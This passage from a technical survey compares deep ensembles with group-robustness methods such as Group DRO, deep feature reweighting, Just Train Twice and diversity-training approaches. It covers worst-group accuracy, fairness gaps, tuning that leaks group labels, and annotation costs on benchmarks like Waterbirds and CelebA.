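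In the age test, the ensemble found more of the true positives among men and made fewer false positive predictions about them. These effects cancelled out, so the number of men it labelled positive did not change. For women, it made fewer false positive predictions but found no more of the true positives, so it labelled fewer women positive. The statistical parity gap grew because the ensemble corrected these mistakes about women. The wider equal opportunity gap is more worrying, because accuracy improved for men in the positive class but not for women in it.

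### Why one group gains more

Schweighofer and colleagues trace these uneven gains to how much the members' predictions differ within each group. They measure this by comparing the log of the mean probability that the members give the correct class with the mean of the logs:

$$\text{DIV}(x,y)=\log\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y\mid x)\Big)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p_m(y\mid x)$$

If two members give the correct class probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the result is 0.22. If both give it 0.5, or both give it 0.2, the result is zero. The average of this quantity differed clearly between the groups in the tests where gaps changed significantly, and was similar between them where the gaps stayed the same.

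Part of this explanation is true by definition. DIV is the amount by which averaging lowers the cross-entropy loss on an example, so a group with a higher average DIV must have a larger drop in loss. The experiments show that accuracy followed the same pattern on these data. The earlier example, where every image had a 30% chance of a correct prediction, shows that accuracy does not have to follow this pattern.

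Both papers therefore rely on the same mechanism, although the effects they report seem to conflict. In the object photographs, the members differed most on the weakest classes, so those classes gained most. In the age test on faces, men gained more, even though single networks already did better on them by the equal opportunity measure. Using different random seeds does not ensure that members differ most on the group where single networks do worst. *OxEnsemble* (2025), which proposes fair ensembles for small medical datasets, likewise treats the earlier fairness gains as observed but not guaranteed. It extends the competence proofs of Theisen and colleagues to fairness and uses them to establish when such gains should occur.

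### Worst-group accuracy and gaps can point in opposite directions

The gap between two groups can grow while both groups improve, and shrink while both get worse. The table uses invented numbers for two groups, A and B, made up entirely of people in the positive class. Accuracy on people in the negative class is assumed to stay above 90%.

| Invented example | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Worst-group accuracy | Equal opportunity gap |
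|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 80% | 70% | 70% | 10 points |
| An ensemble that helps A more | 90% | 74% | 74% | 16 points |
| An ensemble that hurts both | 70% | 68% | 68% | 2 points |

The first ensemble raises worst-group accuracy but widens the equal opportunity gap, while the second lowers worst-group accuracy and narrows the gap.

Statistical parity can conflict with accuracy even more sharply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network labels 46 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women positive. If an ensemble corrects four false positives among the women and changes nothing else, it labels 34 women positive, and the gap rises from 8 points to 12. In UTKFace and CheXpert, the positive class is more common in some groups than in others, so even a perfect classifier would have a statistical parity gap.

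Schweighofer and colleagues found that ensembling significantly raised accuracy in both groups on every task. Neither group's true positive rate fell significantly on any task, and neither group's false positive rate rose significantly. These two rates give the accuracy on each combination of label and attribute, which is how Waterbirds and CelebA define their groups. Worst-group accuracy therefore did not fall significantly on any of the 15 tasks, even where the gaps grew. But it may not have risen either. If women in the positive class were the worst group in the age test, it stayed about the same while average accuracy rose by 2.2 points.

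This removes most of the apparent conflict with Ko and colleagues, who looked mainly at accuracy within each group. Worst-group accuracy is usually the better measure of a defence against shortcuts, because it shows how well the classifier works on the people or images where the shortcut fails. *OxEnsemble* argues similarly that in medicine a minimum standard for every group is often more appropriate than equality. Schweighofer and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Zietlow and colleagues in which standard fairness corrections lowered accuracy for both groups on similar face tasks, a result much like the last row of the table.

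The accuracy gap between groups is still useful for diagnosis, such as the 42-point gap between blond women and blond men in CelebA. An ensemble that raised accuracy by five points on blond men and eight points on blond women would be better on both groups, but the wider gap would suggest that gender still affected its predictions at least as much as before.

### Thresholds and weights

Schweighofer and colleagues narrowed the gaps without retraining any network. They used Hardt post-processing, which gives each group its own threshold for predicting the positive class instead of the usual 0.5. When the target was gender and the groups were younger and older people, this cut the ensemble's statistical parity gap on FairFace from 0.142 to 0.055, while accuracy fell only from 0.913 to 0.911. Ensembles suit the method because their probabilities match actual frequencies better than a single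 network's. A single network was about equally accurate at any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8, so its best threshold varied from run to run, whereas the ensemble's best threshold was clear and consistent.

The method needs group labels on validation data to choose the thresholds, and again for every new image to know which threshold to apply. *OxEnsemble* points out that the images themselves do not come with these labels. A plain ensemble is attractive when a developer lacks group labels, and the method cannot be used in that situation. The thresholds may also transfer poorly to new data. Schweighofer and colleagues chose thresholds on FairFace, aiming for a gap of 0.05 on UTKFace, but reduced the gap only from 0.181 to 0.117.

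The members can also be weighted unequally. Schweighofer and colleagues tried 2,000 random sets of weights and found some that looked better on the X-rays, but the weights chosen on validation data were close to equal and gave no improvement on test data. Giving more weight to members with smaller gaps did not reliably help either, and it requires group labels.

Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, choose the weights for networks that are already trained so that the ensemble's error grows slowly when the mix of classes changes. For weights $w$ and class proportions $q$, let $R(w,q)$ be the ensemble's expected squared error. Their method sets an acceptable error $\tau$ and looks for the weights with the smallest $\kappa$ such that

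$$R(w,q)\le\tau+\kappa\,D(q,q_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{for every } q$$

where $D$ measures how far the proportions have moved from the reference $q_{\text{ref}}$. This requires class labels but no group labels. Cetinkaya and colleagues report better results than several robust training methods on tests that include online comments and news headlines.

However, the protection covers changes between classes, and a minority group can be hidden within a class. Blond women outnumber blond men by 16 to 1 in the CelebA training set, so the average error on the blond class barely reflects the men. Ensemble members that differ only in their seeds also often have similar strengths, so weighting some more than others makes little difference.

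### Scores on the standard benchmarks

Worst-group scores for plain deep ensembles on the usual shortcut benchmarks seem to be rare. The CelebA result of Ko and colleagues is effectively one, because blond men, at 21.80%, are almost certainly the worst group. The usual benchmarks include Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and negation words are the spurious attribute. In CivilComments, it decides whether an online comment is toxic. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, has a version of CivilComments with 450,000 comments and 16 groups. Each group consists of the toxic or the non-toxic comments that mention one demographic identity, and the score is the lowest group accuracy.

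Results from single networks give an idea of how large an ensemble's gain would have to be to matter. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training one network without any correction for groups. The stronger recipe uses longer training and, for images, more random cropping and flipping.

| Worst-group accuracy of one network | Basic recipe | Stronger recipe |
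|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% ± 4.7 | 77.9% ± 3.0 |
| CelebA | 57.6% ± 0.8 | 66.5% ± 2.6 |
| CivilComments | 63.2% ± 1.2 | 69.4% ± 1.2 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% ± 2.3 | 66.5% ± 0.7 |

The stronger recipe added about nine points on each image dataset and still needed only one network at prediction time. An ensemble of basic networks would have to gain more than that to be the better choice, although a developer could also ensemble networks trained with the stronger recipe.

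The spread between runs on Waterbirds is a small sign that averaging might help there. The smallest groups in its test set have 642 images each. If a new seed changed the result on each image independently, accuracy on such a group would typically vary by less than two points between runs. The reported spread is larger than that for both recipes, which suggests that some runs rely on the background more than others. Hidayat found similar differences between seeds at the intermediate numbers of backgrounds where averaging helped most. But the Waterbirds spread is estimated from only a few runs, and worst-group accuracy also depends on when training stops, so only a direct test could show whether averaging helps.

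To and colleagues tested a relative of the deep ensemble that takes less compute. They trained one network, froze it, and then trained several linear classifiers independently on its features, using random balanced subsets of held-out data. This linear ensemble had about the same worst-group accuracy as ordinary last-layer retraining, which averages only three such classifiers, so the extra classifiers evidently added little. They also tried classifiers that assign each image to the class with the nearest learned reference point. When all of these trained on the same subset, worst-group accuracy rose with the first few classifiers and then levelled off.

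These results are weak evidence about full deep ensembles, because classifiers on a frozen network all use the same features, while the members of a deep ensemble can learn different ones. A linear classifier on fixed features also has essentially one best solution for a given set of data, so changing the seed has almost no effect and most of the variation must come from the random subsets.

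## How the ensemble compares with methods that use group labels

Methods that use group labels classify about 90% of images correctly in the worst group of Waterbirds and CelebA, where standard training gets between 45% and 75% right. To match them, an ensemble would have to remove roughly three quarters of the errors that single networks make on those groups. Several recent methods also come close to 90% without group labels, though published scores for supposedly label-free methods often depend on tuning with group labels.

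### What each method does with the labels

The average loss that standard training minimizes is a weighted sum over groups:

$$R(h)=\sum_{g}\pi_g\,R_g(h)$$

Here $R_g(h)$ is the average loss of classifier $h$ on group $g$, and $\pi_g$ is the group's share of the training data, which is 1.2% for waterbirds on land. The methods below all change the weights $\pi_g$ for at least part of the network. A plain ensemble leaves them unchanged, because every member minimizes the original sum.

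Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) needs the group label of every training image. It looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the loss of the worst group as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ R_g(h_\theta)$$

where $h_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$ and $R_g$ is its average loss on the training images in group $g$. Jumping from one worst group to the next would make training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight $q_g$ that changes gradually. The weights start out equal. If $\ell_g$ is the current loss on group $g$, each training step first updates the group weights and then the network:

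$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q \ell_g}}{\sum_{g'}q_{g'}\,e^{\eta_q \ell_{g'}}},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\sum_g q_g\nabla_\theta\,\ell_g$$

Group DRO has two step sizes, $\eta_q$ for the group weights and $\eta_\theta$ for the model parameters. With $\eta_q=0.01$, if one group's loss stays 1.0 above another's for 100 steps, its weight relative to the other group's grows by a factor of 2.7. A large network can memorize the training set, which brings every group's loss close to zero and leaves no high-loss group to upweight. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with unusually strong regularization or early stopping.

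Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is the best-known form of last-layer retraining and needs group labels only on held-out images. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) describes the original procedure, in which the developer trains a network in the standard way and freezes everything except the final linear layer. From half of the validation set, the developer takes every image in the smallest group and an equal number of random images from each of the other groups. The developer fits a new final layer to these images by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, repeats this for ten random selections and averages the results. The developer uses the other half of the validation set to choose the strength of the penalty. DFR assumes that standard training has learned the shape of the bird as well as the background,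 but that the final layer weights them badly.

Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, guesses which training images belong to minority groups. It trains a first network for a limited number of steps $T$ and collects the images that this network misclassifies in an error set $E$. It then trains a second network on data in which every image in $E$ appears $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times:

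$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta),\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda_{\text{up}} & \text{if image } i \text{ is in } E\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training of the first network has to stop early, because otherwise the network could memorize the exceptions and leave the error set $E$ empty. If $E$ contained exactly the 240 Waterbirds training images on mismatched backgrounds and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ were 50, images of waterbirds on land would have 17% of the total weight instead of 1.2%. Neither network trains on group labels, but Liu and colleagues chose $T$, $\lambda_{\text{up}}$, the learning rate and the regularization by worst-group error on a validation set with group labels.

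Class-balanced last-layer retraining follows the same steps as DFR but gives equal weight to each class instead of each group. It needs no group labels for training, and LaBonte and colleagues did not use any to tune it either.

### Published scores

The table below sorts worst-group accuracies by the group labels that each method used. Most come from comparisons in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) and *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). All four papers in the last column used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for their own runs, but they tuned it differently, and many rows repeat figures from the original papers. Wang and colleagues warn that their comparison uses reported results and is not controlled.

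| Group labels used | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard training | 74.9% ± 2.4 | 46.9% ± 2.8 | Wang and colleagues |
| None | Standard training | 69.1% ± 4.7 | 57.6% ± 0.8 | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| None | Just Train Twice, rerun | 71.2% ± 0.5 | 48.3% ± 1.5 | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| None | Class-balanced last-layer retraining | 92.6% ± 0.8 | 73.7% ± 2.8 | LaBonte and colleagues |
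| None | Diverse Prototypical Ensembles | 91.0% ± 0.5 | 81.9% ± 0.2 | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| None | MARLA | 90.1% ± 0.1 | 82.8% ± 0.5 | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| None | Generated images | 89.5% ± 0.1 | 85.7% ± 0.3 | *SAGE* |
| None | XRM with Group DRO | 88.1% | 89.1% | Wang and colleagues |
| Tuning only | Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | Wang and colleagues |
| Tuning only | Automatic feature reweighting | 90.4% ± 1.1 | 82.0% ± 0.5 | Wang and colleagues |
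| Tuning only | MARLA | 90.7% ± 0.2 | 85.0% ± 0.9 | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| Last layer and tuning | DFR | 92.9% ± 0.2 | 88.3% ± 1.1 | Wang and colleagues |
| Last layer and tuning | ProME | 93.1% ± 0.3 | 89.3% ± 0.5 | Wang and colleagues |
| All training images and tuning | Group DRO | 91.4% ± 1.1 | 88.9% ± 2.3 | Wang and colleagues |

MARLA starts from a standard network and finds held-out images for which the network gives the correct class a low probability. It then finds the few directions in the network's features along which these images vary most, and learns a correction to the logits that acts only along those directions. SAGE groups similar training images with CLIP, uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce more images for the rare clusters, and refits the last layer on a balanced set of generated images. It therefore needs two large pretrained models that the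 other methods don't use. XRM infers the groups automatically, so that Group DRO can train on them as if they were real labels. ProME splits the training images in half by how strongly the network's features support their labels, trains the network to have similar losses on both halves, and applies DFR to several saved versions of the network.

Standard training's scores differ by six to eleven points between the two comparisons, with one higher on Waterbirds and the other higher on CelebA, so smaller differences between rows from different papers mean little. Differences near the top of the CelebA column mean even less, because the test set contains only 180 blond men and the 0.8 points between DFR and XRM amount to one or two of them.

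None of these comparisons includes a plain deep ensemble, so they don't show how one would do with the same network, data and tuning. Even Gourabathina and colleagues, who cover 24 baselines, leave it out. The closest published score is the 21.80% on blond men that Ko and colleagues reported for an ensemble of 20 networks. It isn't comparable with the table because they used a smaller network, ResNet-18, and a single one scored 9.44%, far below either standard-training row. They did not test on Waterbirds.

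The share of errors removed gives a rougher comparison, but it depends less on the starting accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' figures, DFR removes 72% of standard training's worst-group errors on Waterbirds and 78% on CelebA. Ko and colleagues' ensemble removed 14% of the errors on blond men. Even in Hidayat's most favourable setting, with synthetic images and mean squared error, eight networks removed 60%. If an ensemble of networks that start at 57.6% worst-group accuracy on CelebA also removed 14% of the errors, it would reach about 64%, well below class-balanced last-layer retraining. The vote calculation does not rule out a much larger gain, since a large vote could nearly double an accuracy of 46.9%, but only if almost all of the networks' correct answers were on images that just over half of them get right.

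### Group labels that return through tuning

The central complaint in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) is that methods advertised as free of group labels still use them to choose settings. This can change results substantially. Just Train Twice scored 81.1% on CelebA when Liu and colleagues tuned it by worst-group accuracy, but 48.3% when Gourabathina and colleagues reran it and tuned it by worst-class accuracy. The second score is below that of standard training in the same table. *SAGE* quotes an even lower score from Asgari and colleagues, 40.6% without group labels in the validation set.

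The average accuracies suggest why. JTT averaged 88.0% on CelebA in the original results but 95.9% in the rerun. With $\lambda_{\text{up}}=1$, JTT is the same as standard training, and larger values lower average accuracy, so a search that selects for average accuracy will tend to choose a value close to 1, which leaves little or no correction. The developer needs worst-group accuracy on the validation set to see that the lower average is worth accepting.

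SELF, which refits the last layer on held-out images where two versions of a network disagree, also scored lower when tuned without group labels. LaBonte and colleagues reported 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA with group labels for tuning, while Gourabathina and colleagues' rerun without them gave 77.4% and 43.6%. A rerun can differ from the original in more than its tuning, so these drops are probably an upper estimate of the effect of tuning without labels. MARLA, which the same researchers ran both ways, lost only 0.6 points on Waterbirds and 2.2 on CelebA.

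The stopping time is also a setting, so a developer who saves the network after every pass through the data and keeps the version with the best worst-group validation accuracy has used group labels, even if nothing else in the procedure refers to groups. Tuning with group labels can make a weak method look strong. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned standard training by worst-group accuracy, it scored 85.5% on Waterbirds, only about one point below the published score for JTT.

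An ensemble needs less tuning than most of these methods. It adds one setting, the number of members, which usually depends on the compute budget. The members still need a learning rate and a stopping time, which a developer without group labels can choose by average validation loss or worst-class accuracy. Worst-class accuracy works better when the worst group makes up a larger share of its class in the validation set. Half of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds validation set are on land, so a ten-point gain in accuracy on those birds raises the accuracy of the waterbird class by five points. Only 6% of the blond people in the CelebA validation set are men, so the same gain on those men raises the accuracy of the blond class by 0.6 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

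Tsirigotis and colleagues propose replacing the missing group labels in the validation criterion with guesses. They pretrain a network on the training images without labels, freeze it, and fit a linear classifier for the target class on top. Because such a simple classifier tends to rely on the spurious attribute, they treat its prediction as a guess at that attribute. If it calls a waterbird a landbird, for example, the bird is probably on land. One could use the same criterion to choose the settings of an ensemble's members, but it will be unreliable if the linear classifier's mistakes have some other cause, such as blurred images.

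### Balance does most of the work

LaBonte and colleagues (2023) split the training data in two, trained a network on one part and refitted its last layer on the other with balanced classes. This beat class-balanced training on all the data by up to 17 points. The result, which they called a "free lunch", was puzzling because both parts had the same imbalance between groups.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that last-layer retraining works because of neural collapse, the tendency of long training to pull the features of all training images in a class towards a single point. The majority group would dominate that point and bias the last layer, while held-out images, whose features hadn't collapsed, would allow a fairer fit. But the features did not collapse even with three times the usual length of training,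 so the researchers dropped the idea.

They then varied the ratio of minority to majority images between 0.05 and 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data at each stage fixed. Refitting the last layer gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. The result at a given ratio was close to what standard training achieved on data with that ratio, and the two had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Refitting gave no clear gain on any of the four datasets when they used the benchmarks' ordinary group ratios without any balancing.

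The share of the total weight that each method gives to the rare group shows what this means for the two image benchmarks:

| Data and weighting | Waterbirds on land | Blond men |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, and every member of a plain ensemble | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Balanced classes, training set | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Balanced classes, validation set | 25% | 3.0% |
| Balanced groups (DFR) | 25% | 25% |

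The Waterbirds validation set is balanced by background within each class, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. LaBonte and colleagues refitted the last layer on half of that set and scored 92.6% with balanced classes, about the same as the 92.4% they got with their own version of DFR. On CelebA, where blond men still have 3% of the weight after the classes are balanced, they scored 73.7% with balanced classes and 87.0% with DFR. The class-balanced method uses no group labels, but its Waterbirds score depends on held-out data that someone had already balanced by background.

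Hill and colleagues attribute part of the "free lunch" on the other datasets to a weak baseline. The earlier work had balanced the classes by sampling the smaller class more often, which harms standard training on CelebA and CivilComments and so left refitting more room to improve. They find that automatic feature reweighting also balances the data implicitly. That method weights each held-out example in proportion to $e^{-\gamma\hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class, with a correction for class size. With $\gamma=5$, an example with $\hat p=0.1$ counts 55 times as much as one with $\hat p=0.9$, and many of the low-probability examples belong to minority groups.

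Averaging does not change these weights. Every member of a Waterbirds ensemble trains on data in which 98% of the birds on land are landbirds, so each member learns to rely on the background, and so does their average. If Hill and colleagues are right, the large gains in the published table come from changing the balance between groups, which averaging cannot do.

Balance is not enough if it rests on too few images. Wang and colleagues kept one set of learned features fixed and refitted the last layer on group-balanced data from different sources, using ten seeds:

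| Source of the balanced data | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 73.8% | 87.6% |
| Validation set | 92.5% | 89.4% |
| Smallest group in the training set | 56 images | 1,387 images |

On Waterbirds, a balanced set from the training data did no better than standard training in the published table. The number of images seems to be the main reason. The network had already trained on those images, which could make them less informative, but this was also true on CelebA, where the difference was under two points.

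### Eight networks or a few hundred labels

A developer whose Waterbirds classifier has low accuracy on its worst group could either train seven more networks or label some examples by group. The ensemble of eight needs eight training runs, eight stored networks and eight forward passes for every prediction. DFR needs one of each, plus the group labels and a logistic regression that takes little compute. Averaging the ten refitted layers adds no compute at prediction time, because the average of linear layers is itself a linear layer.

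Suppose each training run makes 100 passes through the 4,795 images, and processing an image takes three times as much compute in training as in prediction (a common rule of thumb). One training run then takes as much compute as about 1.4 million predictions by a single network, and the seven extra runs take as much as about 10 million. Each ensemble prediction also needs seven extra forward passes, so after about 1.4 million predictions these passes have used more compute than the extra training.

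According to *SAGE*, the largest balanced set that can be drawn from the Waterbirds validation images has 532 images, 133 from each group. If an annotator needs five seconds to mark a background as land or water, labelling 532 images takes about 45 minutes. That figure is low because the validation set is already balanced within each class. If the held-out images had the same mix as the training set, only one in twenty waterbirds would be on land. The annotator would then have to label about 2,650 waterbirds to find 133 on land, and about as many landbirds to find 133 on water. Those 5,300 or so labels would take more than seven hours.

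CelebA lies in between. Its balanced set has 728 images, 182 from each group. To find all 182 blond men, an annotator has to check the gender of all 3,056 blond people in the validation set. Checking about 400 non-blond people is enough to fill the two non-blond groups. All this takes nearly five hours. The annotator could save time by starting with images that the network misclassifies, but the blond men found this way would be harder than average to classify.

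How a method uses the labels also matters. When *SAGE* refitted the last layer once on the 728 CelebA images, without the repeated selections and the penalty that DFR normally uses, worst-group accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 88.3% in the published results.

For a classifier that will make millions of predictions, a day of annotation is probably cheaper than running eight networks, and published results suggest that it helps the minority group more. Developers also need some group labels to find out whether an ensemble improved accuracy on the minority group at all. An ensemble makes more sense when recording the attribute isn't allowed or nobody knows what the attribute is.

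### When nobody can name the attribute

Developers can't use Group DRO or DFR on an unknown attribute, and knowing only some of the attributes carries a risk. Group DRO's objective gives no separate weight to a group that the developer leaves out, whereas standard training weights that group by its share of the data. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any division into groups contains at least one group on which some optimal solution for the other groups does worse than the standard solution, unless the standard solution is already optimal for those other groups. The proof shows that omitting a group can harm it, but doesn't show that such harm is common.

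Their experiments are more encouraging. On CivilComments they revealed one identity at a time (Black, LGBTQ or Muslim) and measured worst-group accuracy over all identities. Standard training scored 48.0%, Group DRO between 62.9% and 66.7%, and DFR between 64.0% and 66.5%, so correcting for one identity evidently helped with others. But automatic feature reweighting scored only about 38%. On records of heart patients with only age revealed, Just Train Twice scored 86.4%, against 91.1% for standard training. A plain ensemble cannot harm an omitted group through reweighting, because its members keep the standard example weights, but a majority vote can still lower accuracy on a group that most members get wrong.

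In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for the unknown attribute using held-out images with class labels and a trained network, which they leave unchanged. For each class, they break the network's internal activations into about ten recurring patterns, or concepts, and show which image patches express each one most strongly. For every misclassified image, they then work out how the activations would have to change to correct the mistake. A concept is suspect if the correction tends to add it when the network missed the class and to remove it when the network wrongly predicted the class. For instance, the correction would add "sea" to the activations for a waterbird on land that the network had failed to recognize.

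On Waterbirds, the suspect concepts were mostly background. Suppressing them at prediction time raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and up to 10.4 points on CelebA, without retraining. The CelebA concepts matched gender only weakly, so a person looking at the patches might not have guessed the attribute. Where the patches do make the attribute obvious, the developer can label it and move on to DFR. The search relies on misclassified images, so the held-out set must include some images on which the shortcut fails.

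The stand-in attribute of Tsirigotis and colleagues can also correct the training itself, through a method known as logit adjustment. With $h(x)_y$ for the network's logit for class $y$ and $z$ for the attribute, training fits

$$p(y\mid x,z)\ \propto\ \exp\big(h(x)_y+\log\hat p(y\mid z)\big)$$

where $\hat p(y\mid z)$ is the share of training images with attribute $z$ that have label $y$. The effect is easiest to see with the true backgrounds. There are 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds on land, so the added term favours "landbird" by $\log(3498/56)=4.1$. To classify a waterbird on land correctly during training, the network has to outweigh that with other evidence, such as the shape of the bird. At test time the added term is dropped, and with it the preference that the background had supplied. Tsirigotis and colleagues put the linear classifier's predictions in place of $z$, so the correction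 is only as good as those guesses.

They also tested a harder case, in which some combinations of label and attribute never appear in training. Their images show a robot arm holding objects, with shape as the label and colour as the spurious attribute, and at test time known shapes appear in new colours. Most existing methods did no better than standard training, but logit adjustment consistently did. Methods that reweight groups cannot reweight a group that has no examples. The members of an ensemble have no examples of the missing group either, so any gain from averaging would have to come from core features that some of them happened to learn.

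### Averaging networks that are already corrected

A developer with group labels can combine correction with averaging by making each member of the ensemble a Group DRO network or a standard network with a refitted last layer. The vote calculation suggests that this could do better than averaging alone. In the earlier example, where each network had a 30% chance of classifying any image in the group correctly, a vote among nine lowered accuracy. If a correction first raises that chance to 70%, the same vote raises accuracy to 90%. Averaging reinforces whatever most runs already do, so it is most useful after another method has made most runs classify the group correctly.

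Neither of the two recent comparisons includes an ensemble of Group DRO or DFR networks, but the spread between runs gives some indication of how much ensembling might help. DFR's scores on Waterbirds have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If new seeds changed the result on each image independently, and every image were equally likely to fail, the deviation for a group of 642 images would be about 1.0 points. The smaller observed deviation suggests that the runs mostly fail on the same images, which would leave little for averaging to correct. Group DRO's deviation of 2.3 points on CelebA is about what independent failures on 180 images would produce, so an ensemble might gain more there. Both deviations come from only a few runs, and the worst group may differ between runs.

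### What a fair comparison would look like

A direct test would run each correction (none, class-balanced last-layer retraining, DFR, Just Train Twice and Group DRO) with both single networks and ensembles, all using the same pretrained ResNet-50 and the same augmentations. The experimenter would report accuracy for every group at each ensemble size, because average accuracy can rise while a minority group's accuracy falls. The single-network score should be the mean over the ensemble's members, so that an unusually good or bad single network doesn't distort the measured gain from ensembling.

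When tuning, the experimenter should try the same number of settings for each method and choose among them twice, once by worst-class accuracy and once by worst-group accuracy. The difference between the two results measures how much each method gains from group labels in tuning. The validation images should come from the training set, or from data with the same mix of groups, because using the balanced validation set of Waterbirds indirectly gives the methods some group information. To cover unknown attributes, the experimenter could tune on one attribute and test on another, as Gourabathina and colleagues did.

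An ensemble of eight networks uses eight times the compute of a single network. Methods that produce one network should be allowed the same compute, for instance to train a larger network or to do eight runs and keep the network that scores best on the permitted validation measure.

The size of the test sets limits how small a difference such an experiment can detect. With the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set and an accuracy near 89%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.6 points. For the 642 waterbirds on land, at 93%, it is about 2 points. Comparing methods image by image on the same test set would narrow these margins. Moving some of CelebA's 1,387 blond men from the training set to the test set would also narrow the CelebA margin, but it would make the training problem harder.

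Twenty-four standard networks would make three separate ensembles of eight, which is enough for a first estimate of how much ensembles vary. Both kinds of last-layer retraining can reuse those networks, so only Group DRO and Just Train Twice would need separate training runs.

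## Training the members to disagree

When every network learns the same shortcut, a developer can change the training so that the networks learn different rules. Several methods add a loss term that is high when two members are too alike. These methods have worked best with unlabelled images in which the shortcut is no longer correlated with the class. With such images, one method reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy on a hard version of Waterbirds, compared with 34.8% for a plain ensemble. But a member that differs from the others may also be worse, so someone has to work out which member to trust.

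### Heads with independent predictions

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, start from photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background both fit these data perfectly. Their method, DivDis, tries to learn both rules and leaves the choice for later. It uses one network with several final layers, or heads, and a set of unlabelled images from the setting where the classifier will be used (the target images). With $f_i$ for head $i$ and $\hat y_i$ for its prediction, training minimizes

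$$\sum_i \mathcal L_{\text{xent}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the labelled training images. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target images, which is zero when knowing one prediction doesn't help to guess the other. The third keeps each head's mix of predicted classes close to an expected mix $p(y)$. Without it, a head could make its mutual information with every other head zero by always predicting "cow".

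Lee and colleagues train the heads to make independent predictions instead of opposite ones, because a head that reverses every prediction of another still uses the same features. The balanced Waterbirds validation set suits this loss because the predictions of a head that uses the bird and a head that uses the background have zero mutual information there.

The DivDis experiment removed the minority groups from the Waterbirds training set, so that the background always matched the bird, and used the original validation images as unlabelled target images. A plain ensemble of two networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8% ± 1.0. Picking the better of the two with the help of some labelled target images gave 36.0%, so neither network can have made much use of the bird. Picking the better of two DivDis heads in the same way gave 82.4% ± 1.9. The 46-point gain over the better ensemble network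 therefore comes from the training, not from the labels used for picking.

The same paper reports 7.0% for a single network on this dataset. Given the ceiling on two-class ensembles, an average of two such networks could reach at most 14%, so the two results presumably come from networks trained differently.

DivDis was also tested on Shah and colleagues' images, which each show a digit above a photograph. It classified the photograph correctly in over 75% of them, while standard training, Group DRO and Just Train Twice did no better than guessing.

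### Disagreement outside the training data

D-BAT, the method of Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains complete networks one after another. The first, $h_1$, gets standard training. The second, $h_2$, has to fit the same labelled images while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled images $\tilde x$ from outside the training distribution. For two classes, its loss is, up to a constant factor,

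$$\sum_{(x,y)}\ell(h_2(x),y)\;-\;\alpha\sum_{\tilde x}\log\big(p_1^{(0)}p_2^{(1)}+p_1^{(1)}p_2^{(0)}\big)$$

where $p_1^{(0)}$ is the probability that the first network gives class 0 on $\tilde x$, and so on. The bracket is the chance that the two networks would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Suppose the first network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9. If the second also gives 0.9, the bracket is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives 0.1, the bracket is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. A third network would have to disagree with both earlier ones.

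Pagliardini and colleagues prove in a very simple case that training a second network to disagree with the first on unlabelled data makes it use a new feature. Colour and shape each take the value 0 or 1. In the training data both always equal the label, and the first network uses colour. In the unlabelled data, colour and shape always differ. On an example with colour 1 and shape 0, the first network predicts 1, so the second must predict 0, the value of shape. Predicting the label from shape is the only rule that fits the training data and disagrees with the first network on every unlabelled example.

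They trained pairs of networks on three natural datasets. In Camelyon17, the classifier has to find tumours in tissue images, and the test images come from a hospital not in the training set. Office-Home has 65 kinds of everyday object in different visual styles. The table gives average test accuracy, not worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Source of the unlabelled images | Better standard network | Two standard networks, averaged | Better D-BAT network | Two D-BAT networks, averaged |
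|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Test distribution | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.7% | 87.5% |
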